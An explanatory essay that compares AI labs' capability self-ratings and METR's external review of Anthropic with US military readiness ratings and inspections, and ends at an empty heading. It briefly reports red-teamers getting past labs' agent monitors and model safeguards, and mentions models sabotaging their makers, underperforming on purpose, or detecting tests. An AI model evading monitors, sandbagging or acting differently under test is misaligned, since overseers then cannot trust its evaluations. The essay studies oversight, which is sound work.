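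Even with a perfect scale and baseline, a lab would still need a rule for handling uncertainty, because METR's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is 2. An estimate of 1.9 would not require action if the lab must act only when its best estimate reaches the threshold, but it would if the lab must act unless it can rule out a doubling. Under the second rule, even an estimate of 1.4 would require action if the interval were wide enough. A lab could choose the rule in advance, and doing so would probably matter more than any improvement in the index.

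The number was still useful. METR could point out that one of Anthropic's indicators was at 1.97 when the company had told the public "not yet". Nobody can make a complaint that precise about whether a model "significantly" helps people build weapons. Critics who think the true figure is 1.4 or 1.63 can also explain exactly which choice they would have made differently. But Anthropic ultimately declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

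### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed eight days later that labs agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

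A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes that labs commit not to cross a first limit until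 they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

Perplexity avoids some of the problems of rule-out tests. It can keep falling after models have passed every exam, and a lab can measure it before the later stages of training that turn a predictor into an agent, so deliberate underperformance is probably less of a worry. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which ability will be dangerous. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". But because perplexity isn't tied to any particular ability, it can't show what a model is able to do.

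In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks using perplexity is much better than limiting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

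Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve but pointed out that each lab measures loss on its own code, so the labs' losses can't be compared. A lab with tidy, repetitive code would get a lower loss than one with messy code, even if their models were equally good.

Labs also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln(*p*) adds up to 200 for each. One lab splits the passage into 250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80. The other splits it into 320 and reports 0.625. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second lab would have to stop.

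Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing on the same text. That text would have to stay out of every lab's training data, and someone would have to maintain it.

Kaplan's other main objection is harder to address. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but much of recent models' capability comes from later stages. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's capability index GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. That gap is about a year's progress at Anthropic's earlier, slower pace, and it does not show up in perplexity. Kaplan argues that if labs agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

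Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve without a change in perplexity. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75). If the same were true of the leading labs, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially since labs subject to a cap would have more reason to look for other ways to improve. A cap that halved the speed would still delay progress, but would not stop it.

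The services' goals for C-1 and C-2 covered a unit's resources, which improved in more areas than its ability to fight did. A perplexity limit would create the reverse problem, because labs would hold the measured input constant while the abilities it was supposed to limit kept growing.

### What a number can settle

A number works best when raters use it to answer a narrow question written down before the result is known, such as whether the Chinook met its goal or whether a model failed a task that any dangerous model could do. A rater who wants a more favorable answer then has to falsify the data or publicly change the question, and both are harder than writing "not significant".

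But objective metrics only move the judgement to other decisions. In Mattis's case, the judgement was whether to keep the target after a bad year, and at Anthropic it was about the baseline. Under Pachocki's plan, labs that reached the limit would have to decide whether their monitoring was good enough to go further. Optimism can bias these decisions just as it can bias a commander's upgrade, and they are often harder to notice because the result still looks like a measurement.

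A lab can make this harder for itself. It can fix the baseline and the choice of models before it calculates anything, decide what it will do if the interval includes the threshold, and name a replacement for each test before models saturate the current one. When it changes a metric, it can report both the old and new versions for a year, as the Navy could have done with its lost days. But a reader would still have to trust the lab's figures. Anthropic's index relies mostly on private benchmarks, and OpenAI measures perplexity on private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the results, while Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the labs.

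## Does independent inspection keep ratings honest?

A lab's figures are easier to believe if someone outside the lab has seen the data behind them. Independent inspectors do not answer to the party being rated and can see the underlying evidence. The US armed forces have used inspectors for well over a century. These inspectors have been good at finding faults that units had missed or hidden, but less good at getting them fixed.

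### The Navy's inspection board

Congress created the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey in 1882, when many ships on the Navy's books were no longer fit for service. By law, the Navy must have each ship examined at least once every three years "if practicable". The inspectors specialize in particular kinds of equipment. They work for the Navy but not for the ship's captain, and neither's career depends on making the other look good.

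Over several days, inspectors take the ship to sea and make the crew run the engines at full power, swing the rudder hard from side to side, drop the anchor and test the weapons. They list every defect they find and grade the ship's main systems. The full-power run mostly settles whether the engines are in good order, so the inspectors rely less on the captain's opinion.

Inspectors also catch many defects that crews miss. In the Navy's 2017 review, crews had recorded only 18 percent of defects. At that rate, an admiral who relied on a crew's list would not know about 164 of a ship's 200 defects.

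For most of the board's history, crews knew months ahead when an inspection was coming and spent much of that time cleaning, repairing and rehearsing. Some of this work was useful beyond the inspection, since a repaired pump will also work in a war. But the grade then described the ship at its best. A pass was therefore weaker evidence than a failure, since a ship that failed after months of preparation probably had serious problems.

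In 2008 the cruiser USS *Chosin* and the destroyer USS *Stout* both failed inspection. After the newspaper Navy Times reported that inspectors had found the ships unfit for combat, the Navy began to classify the inspection reports. It had a good reason to keep details of individual ships secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which ship has a broken radar. But that reason doesn't justify withholding totals for the whole fleet, just as it didn't justify withholding totals for the Afghan ratings.

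The board kept inspecting ships after its findings were classified, and Navy leaders could still read them, but fewer people outside the Navy could ask why a ship had failed or whether anyone had repaired it. No evidence shows that secrecy caused the rise in broken equipment over the next few years, and budgets and long deployments are more likely causes. But secrecy did reduce the public embarrassment an admiral risked by postponing repairs.

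Congress reversed both practices in August 2018, a year after the collisions in the Pacific. From January 2020, the board had to examine ships in service with "minimal notice" to their crews. The same law required an annual report on the condition of the fleet, in a form the Navy could release to the public without redactions. This seems a sensible compromise, because Congress can see whether the condition of destroyers is getting worse without the Navy revealing to an enemy which ones are vulnerable.

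### Nuclear weapons and perfect scores

The Air Force inspects its nuclear units to check that they can store, guard and move weapons safely. Most of the inspectors come from the unit's higher command, and a separate Pentagon agency also carries out or oversees some inspections. In 2003, according to the Washington Post, half of the units inspected failed, the worst result since the inspections began. The 5th Bomb Wing at Minot, North Dakota, was among those that failed.

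On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot loaded a B-52 bomber with what they thought were 12 unarmed cruise missiles. Six had nuclear warheads. The crews had skipped several checks that would have revealed the mistake, and before take-off an officer inspected only one of the two racks, the one with no warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the weapons were missing, and they went without the required protection.

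The inspectors had therefore given a warning at the same unit four years before it made the mistake. The inspections may have prevented accidents, though nobody knows how many. But an inspection shows how a unit behaves when inspectors are watching, and the crews at Minot skipped their checks on an ordinary working day.

The wing had to requalify before it could handle nuclear weapons again. In May 2008, after months of preparation and under close scrutiny from the Air Force, it failed another inspection, mostly over security. Inspectors found one guard playing a game on a mobile phone. A unit that wants to pass and knows the test date can still fail if the inspectors are independent and look closely.

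In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed a different problem at Malmstrom, a nuclear missile base in Montana. Investigators looking into drug use had found that launch officers were sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, sometimes by text message. The investigation eventually implicated about half of the base's launch officers.

The pass mark was 90 percent, and most of the officers could probably have reached it honestly. But commanders used the scores to help decide whom to promote, so anything below 100 percent looked like a failure. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded after talking to officers that they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass.

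The demand was unreasonable because even an officer who knew the material well would rarely meet it. Suppose an officer knows the answer to 95 percent of the questions and takes three 30-question tests a month. The chance of a perfect score is about 21 percent on one test (0.95 to the power of 30) and about 1 percent on all three. A squadron in which nearly everyone always gets 100 percent is therefore either extraordinarily good or cheating, and its scores no longer help a commander find the officers who need more training.

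Malmstrom ran these tests itself, but an outside inspector's grade can have the same effect if careers depend on it. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the monthly tests pass or fail, so an officer who could score 93 percent no longer had a reason to seek a perfect score.

The reviews that followed also found that maintenance crews at the three missile bases had been sharing one set of the tools needed to attach warheads, sending it between bases by courier. Because the crews could keep working this way, the shortage did not look like an emergency. An inspector who checks only whether a job was done correctly may never find out that the unit lacks the equipment it needs.

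### Why GAO and SIGAR could find things out

The Navy's board and the Air Force's inspectors belong to the services they inspect, but GAO works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them at will. Federal agencies must by law give GAO their records, and GAO can sue if they refuse. It usually publishes its reports with the agency's reply, so readers can compare the two.

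SIGAR had a narrower job and existed for less time, but it had similar advantages. Congress created it in 2008 to oversee the money spent on rebuilding Afghanistan and required it to report every quarter. The law required agencies to cooperate, and SIGAR had to report any unreasonable refusal. When the Pentagon and the State Department refused to cooperate with its inquiry into the Afghan collapse, SIGAR could not force them to, but it could tell Congress and the public about the refusal.

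Both bodies worked with secrets. GAO reads classified readiness reports, and the Pentagon checks what GAO may publish. This check does less damage than it might, because members of Congress and cleared staff can read the classified version. An agency that calls an embarrassing finding secret can keep it from the public, but the people who control its budget can still read it.

However, GAO cannot order anyone to do anything. It warned about training on the ships in Japan two years before the collisions. It had a legal mandate, good access and a public report, and it was right, but no one had both the power and the will to act on its warning in time.

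### When Anthropic must call in reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable" (it has crossed the automated-research threshold) and the Risk Report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. This is a safeguard, because the trust could insist on a review even if the executives disagreed. The trust has no similar say over whether a model is highly capable, although it can also request a review for any other reason.

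The rule requires outside review only after the company has given itself an unfavourable rating, but overly favourable ratings most need a second opinion. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, so it was not required to have that claim reviewed. To its credit, Anthropic let METR review the claim anyway, but a company under more pressure could have done only what the rule required.

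Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, its next Risk Report could be the first to require a review. This isn't certain, because the rule refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration on its overall pace and on models it expects to build. It could argue that no existing model is "highly capable", though the argument would look bad. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's plans for this threshold include outside review of its Risk Reports, with no condition about redactions.

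The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Anthropic consults the board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company. They may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, and the same goes for their bosses. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them.

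Reviewers receive the report with only those redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound, list their disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They must also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any hides something that matters to a disagreement. They may publish anything except confidential information.

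The timing of the review is weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so the review can embarrass them or improve the next report, but it will usually come too late to change the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report, and may require this later.

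About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, a review the policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time with the right approvals without asking whether a survey of 16 employees was enough to support its conclusion. The Navy's risk plans for expired certifications in Japan would often have passed such a check.

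### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a lab's self-rating so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Park (2026) reports in a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, that four main authors did the work, equivalent to about two and a half people full time. That is roughly half a year of one person's work to examine a company whose research was changing every week.

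Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on how it divided computing power between areas of training. Lorica also lists staffing data and employee surveys. METR interviewed about 15 employees as well. It called this access unprecedented, and it is hard to think of another AI company that had shown outsiders as much of its research.

But the METR team had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. The team worked on Anthropic's computers for security. As Brinsa notes, it neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Its review was like a Navy inspection in which the inspectors read the engine logs and question the engineers but do not run the engines.

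Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also removed one check midway through the inspection, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check, which was part of the original agreement, covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but any grade is harder to trust when the party being inspected can remove items partway through, as if a ship's captain could take the engine room off the list.

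METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. None of this suggests that the assessment was lenient, but it shows that an inspector can need a company's goodwill even when the company isn't paying it.

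On 22 October, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the public got a shorter version on 5 November. Under their agreement, METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the existence of redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

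The missing evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing a method for doubling the pace of AI research could make the whole industry more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

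METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so others who saw it might have disagreed with METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, had argued in September that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra wrote that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a good investigation from a poor one, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

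The November assessment fell well short of this standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. GAO also withholds material from the public, but it gives the secret version to Congress. No law gave any public body a right to METR's full report, so Anthropic, the company being assessed, controlled who else could see the evidence.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, before the assessment was finished, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to refuse the audit.

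METR's record eases some of the concern about its independence. It said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and that its August statement was less informative than it should have been. METR also doesn't need Anthropic's money. Its *Updates* lists around $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. People with friends at a company can still criticise it, and experts who know nobody at the labs would be hard to find in a field this small.

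Gyges has the better argument on staff and authority. METR cannot demand a document, delay a release or order a correction, and has not claimed that it can. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did not intend to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. If readers see METR's name next to a lab's rating and assume that somebody has audited it, they trust the rating more than METR asked them to.

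Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", separate from the eleven-week assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

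Anthropic has given six people at METR internal access similar to that of employees and has no veto over whether METR publishes its risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). That access is a considerable improvement on a small team having to ask for each file, because the six might notice a problem that nobody would have thought to request documents about, such as a safety filter that has been off for eleven months.

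One risk of this arrangement is that inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may come to see things their way. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision. The review, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that examiners had often deferred to the banks, even though they had legal authority that METR's six lack.

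### Reading a report or testing a system

METR's other reviews of Anthropic were lighter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two models were very unlikely to sabotage their makers in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR's comments led to changes before publication. METR conceded at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

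For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope. It did not do this in its review of the February Risk Report, which relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

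Anthropic had summarised the missing evidence instead of quoting it, so the omission did not appear as blacked-out text. A reviewer who checks only the redactions will therefore overlook much of what a company has withheld. However, METR published both its review of the original report and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the review had changed.

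On 20 October 2026, METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, more than two months after Anthropic had published it. All these reviews began with an argument that the lab had written. This is a reasonable way to catch a bad argument, but it gives reviewers little chance of finding facts that the lab doesn't know.

Reviewers are more likely to find such facts by attacking the system themselves. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

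These exercises are the labs' closest equivalent to the Navy's full-power run. They needed one or two people and three weeks, and they found flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. They also avoid the problem at Malmstrom, where perfect scores helped people get promoted. Nobody at a lab gets promoted for a perfect score from METR, because METR doesn't give scores. If customers or regulators start to demand a clean result, labs will have a reason to choose testers who attack less aggressively.

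### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, often before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American body in August 2024. The two institutes' first joint exercise tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

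In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer for the customer. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Self-ratings would probably have missed at least some of these problems, since the companies had already tested the same products.

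Government testers have some advantages over METR. They can consult officials who hold secret knowledge of weapons, and a lab can tell them things that it would not publish. Their findings also go directly to a public authority. But a lab normally takes part by agreement, whereas a destroyer's captain cannot refuse inspection by the Navy's board. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute.

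Short tests before release may show that a model can help plan a cyberattack, but not how the company decided whether the model had crossed a threshold or what its leaders knew at the time. A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Investigating the company itself requires documents and interviews, and METR's assessment is a better precedent for that.

### What the law requires

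California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

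The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives labs a reason to write carefully, but it would probably not catch the optimism in most of the ratings discussed so far, because the people who wrote those ratings could honestly say they believed them.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched properly and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The companies also send the European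 Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including the results of outside evaluations.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. These legal powers are much closer to those of the Navy's board than anything in California, but the Commission needs people who can carry out the evaluations. METR is already giving the AI Office technical assistance.

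OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written partly to show how the company complies with the California law and the European code, includes a section on outside expert input. A company that sells models worldwide may find it easier to follow the stricter rule everywhere. But it could also keep a European evaluation private, and American readers would then gain little from it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators would report incidents, help assess both training and finished models, and check that companies keep their safety commitments. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. Also in late 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to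 work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company that pledges to work with evaluators still makes most of the important choices, including which evaluators to invite and what to show them. Gyges objects that the bank comparison is misleading because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Congress could address that objection by giving evaluators a legal right of access and making them accountable to a public body.

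Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing and verifying, because labs rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish a lot of evidence. A Navy inspector knows what full power means for a given ship, but METR had to work out how to measure research speed during its assessment. She is probably right for now, though an investigator also needs access that a company can't withdraw.

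### What an inspection needs

Several properties made the military inspections informative, but the inspections often changed little because they lacked others. The table compares four kinds of inspection. The METR column covers the eleven-week assessment, not the team now working in Anthropic's offices.

| Property | Navy board | GAO | METR at Anthropic | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
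| Basis for access | Law | Law | Invitation | Mostly agreement |
| Who pays | The Navy | Congress | METR's donors, with free AI use from Anthropic | Governments |
| Direct testing | Yes | Rarely; mostly records and interviews | No; records and interviews | Yes |
| Surprise | Minimal notice since 2020 | No | No | No |
| Who can see everything | Navy leaders | Congress, subject to clearance | Anthropic, apart from METR itself | The government concerned |
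| What the public sees | Fleet-wide results, under the 2018 law | Most findings, minus secrets | Main conclusions without most of the key evidence | Some results |
| Power to force a fix | None of its own | None | None | None |

METR's assessment compares well on expertise and source of funding. METR could also publish an unwelcome conclusion, which is an important strength. The assessment is weakest where Anthropic could change the terms by refusing a request, dropping a check or withholding the evidence.

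No one listed in the table can force a fix, so a right to inspect would not be enough by itself. The Navy's board can fail a ship, but an admiral decides whether it sails. Agencies must at least tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what they will do about GAO's recommendations. Anthropic's policy sets no equivalent deadline for answering its reviewers. Adding one would take little effort and reveal no secrets, and readers could then see which criticisms the company had accepted or rejected and whether it had kept its promises.

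## Do standard definitions keep ratings honest?

An inspector needs a definition to check a rating against. If every rater writes its own, two honest ratings may not be comparable. The Pentagon has been trying for more than 25 years to get its services to report readiness in the same terms. It has largely brought them into one reporting system, but for much of that time commanders used the same answer to mean different things. AI labs don't yet use even the same terms.

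### Building one system for every service

Congress ordered the new system, DRRS, in the defence act for fiscal year 1999. The Pentagon set out its plan for it in 2002, and in November 2004 told commanders to rate named tasks "yes", "qualified yes" or "no". The older system, built around the C-level, was better at showing what a unit had than what it could do. Under DRRS, units of the same type, such as tank battalions or destroyers, were supposed to rate themselves on the same tasks, under the same conditions and to the same standards. A planner could then search the whole force for units able to do a particular job.

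GAO found that by September 2009 the Pentagon had committed about $96.5 million to DRRS, and the date for full capability had slipped from 2007 to 2014. The director was the programme office's only full-time government employee. The services had played little part in deciding what the system should do, and when the Joint Staff finally led a review of what was missing, the review added 530 requirements. The office had no recorded test results for at least 20 of the 63 software updates.

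The organisation in charge of DRRS, a system meant to make readiness ratings more accurate, rated its own project far too favourably. It told the Pentagon's oversight boards that the system was on track for cost, schedule and performance, without mentioning these problems or highlighting any risks. One board's chair said the board had no way to check such claims.

Users could not rely on the results either. When two commands searched DRRS for the same type of helicopter, one found thousands and the other found hundreds. Searches for a particular skill returned too many people, because the system did not reflect that someone with several specialties can fill only one post at a time.

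The services also kept their own systems. The Army and Navy built versions that passed data to DRRS. The Air Force and Marine Corps had no working link, so their units faced having to report everything twice. When the programme office offered the Marine Corps a tool for entering data, the Marines sent back 163 pages describing its deficiencies and stopped reviewing it.

The new mission ratings were a step backwards in one respect, because they had no computed result to compare with the commander's rating. Units compute the C-level by a fixed rule, so anyone can see when a commander has departed from the result. In one review of Army data, GAO found that commanders had changed fewer than 10 percent of overall grades. Nobody could make the same count for the new ratings. One commander rated a mission "qualified" although most of the tasks essential to it were rated "no". Others gave the same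 rating to missions with many tasks rated "yes" and as few as one rated "qualified".

### What "qualified" meant

In 2011 GAO reported on visits to 33 Army and 20 Marine Corps units. Officials at Marine Corps headquarters said "qualified" meant a unit had trained for the mission but was not certified, while officials at some units said it meant the unit had not yet trained for the mission but should be able to do it. The difference matters to a commander who needs a unit on short notice.

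The office running DRRS accepted this inconsistency because commanders were supposed to explain a "qualified" answer in their comments. GAO estimated that they did so in about 94 percent of the Marine Corps reports. That is a good defence when someone reads a single report, but it doesn't help someone who counts the "qualified" units across a service, because the count mixes trained and untrained units.

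The services also connected the two kinds of rating differently. The Army required a C-4 unit to explain a "yes" answer, while the Marine Corps required any unit at C-3 or below to answer "no". The hypothetical tank battalion, which is C-3 because too few of its crews have qualified, could therefore have answered "yes" in the Army but not in the Marine Corps.

Many units did not follow these rules. In the Marine Corps, between 24 and 33 percent of units each month gave ratings that did not match. In the Army, the share of C-4 units answering "yes" rose from about 14 percent in January 2009 to more than 21 percent two years later, even though the Army had issued clearer guidance in between.

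Part of that rise may come from another change in the same guidance. The Army told units in the recovery phase that often follows a deployment to report C-5, whatever their real condition, so that headquarters could see which units were recovering. If many of these units had previously reported C-4 and "no", removing them would have raised the share of "yes" answers among the remaining C-4 units. GAO objected that C-5 now hid how ready the recovering units were. The Pentagon replied that the units' task ratings still showed what they could do, and rejected GAO's recommendation to find another label.

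### What the services share now

The Pentagon approved the move from the old system to the central version of DRRS in March 2016, according to DOT&E, its operational testing office. Congress strengthened the law two years later. The U.S. Code section *Readiness reporting system* now requires a single authoritative system and forbids service-specific ones, but it also directs the Secretary of Defense to authorise exceptions.

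Congress gave the services until October 2020 to move to the central system. The Coast Guard's *FY19 NDAA Required Readiness Reporting* (2019) told its cutters and special units to start using it, and noted that the service had gone through several reporting tools in 40 years. The Marine Corps was about a year late. Its *DRRS-MC Consolidation to DRRS* (2021) scheduled the move for 22 October 2021 and said existing screens would stay, so that thousands of users would not need retraining. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described DRRS as including service-specific systems, to accommodate the services' different reporting requirements.

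The Pentagon has done more to unify what the ratings mean. The Department of Defense's *Readiness Reporting Guidance for the Defense Readiness Reporting System* (2024) calls for a "common language" of essential tasks. It also settles the old disagreement between the Army and the Marine Corps by barring any unit at C-3 or C-4 from rating itself fully capable of the mission it was designed for. Such a unit may still rate itself fully capable of another assigned mission that needs fewer resources, so the invented battalion could rate itself fully capable of guarding a supply route.

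Under the same instruction, commanders may no longer raise or lower the C-level on subjective grounds unless a general or admiral above them grants a waiver. The report must name that officer and explain the reason. This is much stricter than the Army's 2010 rules.

Commanders still need judgement to rate their missions, and the instruction lists "judgment" and "experience" among the things they must consider. The mission rating was supposed to add something the C-level missed, but now that the two are tied together, a commander with an under-resourced but unusually capable unit can no longer rate the unit fully capable of its main mission.

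### Three labs and one danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that help relatively weak attackers use biological weapons. The table compares each lab's first such threshold. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google DeepMind's comes from the version METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
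| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known threat | Cause harm |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | Enough to add to the expected harm |
| How bad the result could be | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | No minimum in the definition | Severe scale |
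| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Harm expected without the model |

Suppose a model can guide a science graduate through making a known poison far better than any tool from 2021 could. The poison could kill only a few people, and the model doesn't help anyone use it. On a plain reading, this model crosses OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which requires help with deployment and a potential for catastrophe. It probably doesn't cross Google DeepMind's either.

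A second model is useless to beginners but very helpful to a small group of trained biologists with little money, who could now do severe harm. This one could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, because people with few resources may still have plenty of skill. It would not cross the first threshold at the other two labs. (Both have a higher threshold for helping experts, but it covers new or more dangerous weapons.)

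These are edge cases, and a model that keeps improving will probably cross all three thresholds before long. But the labs could announce their crossings months apart, and a reader would naturally conclude that one model was more dangerous or one lab more cautious.

The definitions for automated research differ in more measurable ways. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Critical level as requiring a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

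A hypothetical lab's models gained 15 points on a capability index in 2024, its best year before AI did much of the work. They now gain 45 points a year, mostly because of AI. That is three times as fast, so the lab has crossed Anthropic's threshold, but it would need to gain 75 points a year to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's lower level, High, might apply sooner, but comparing "threshold met" at one lab with "not Critical" at another would not show which was progressing faster.

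### What the labs agree on

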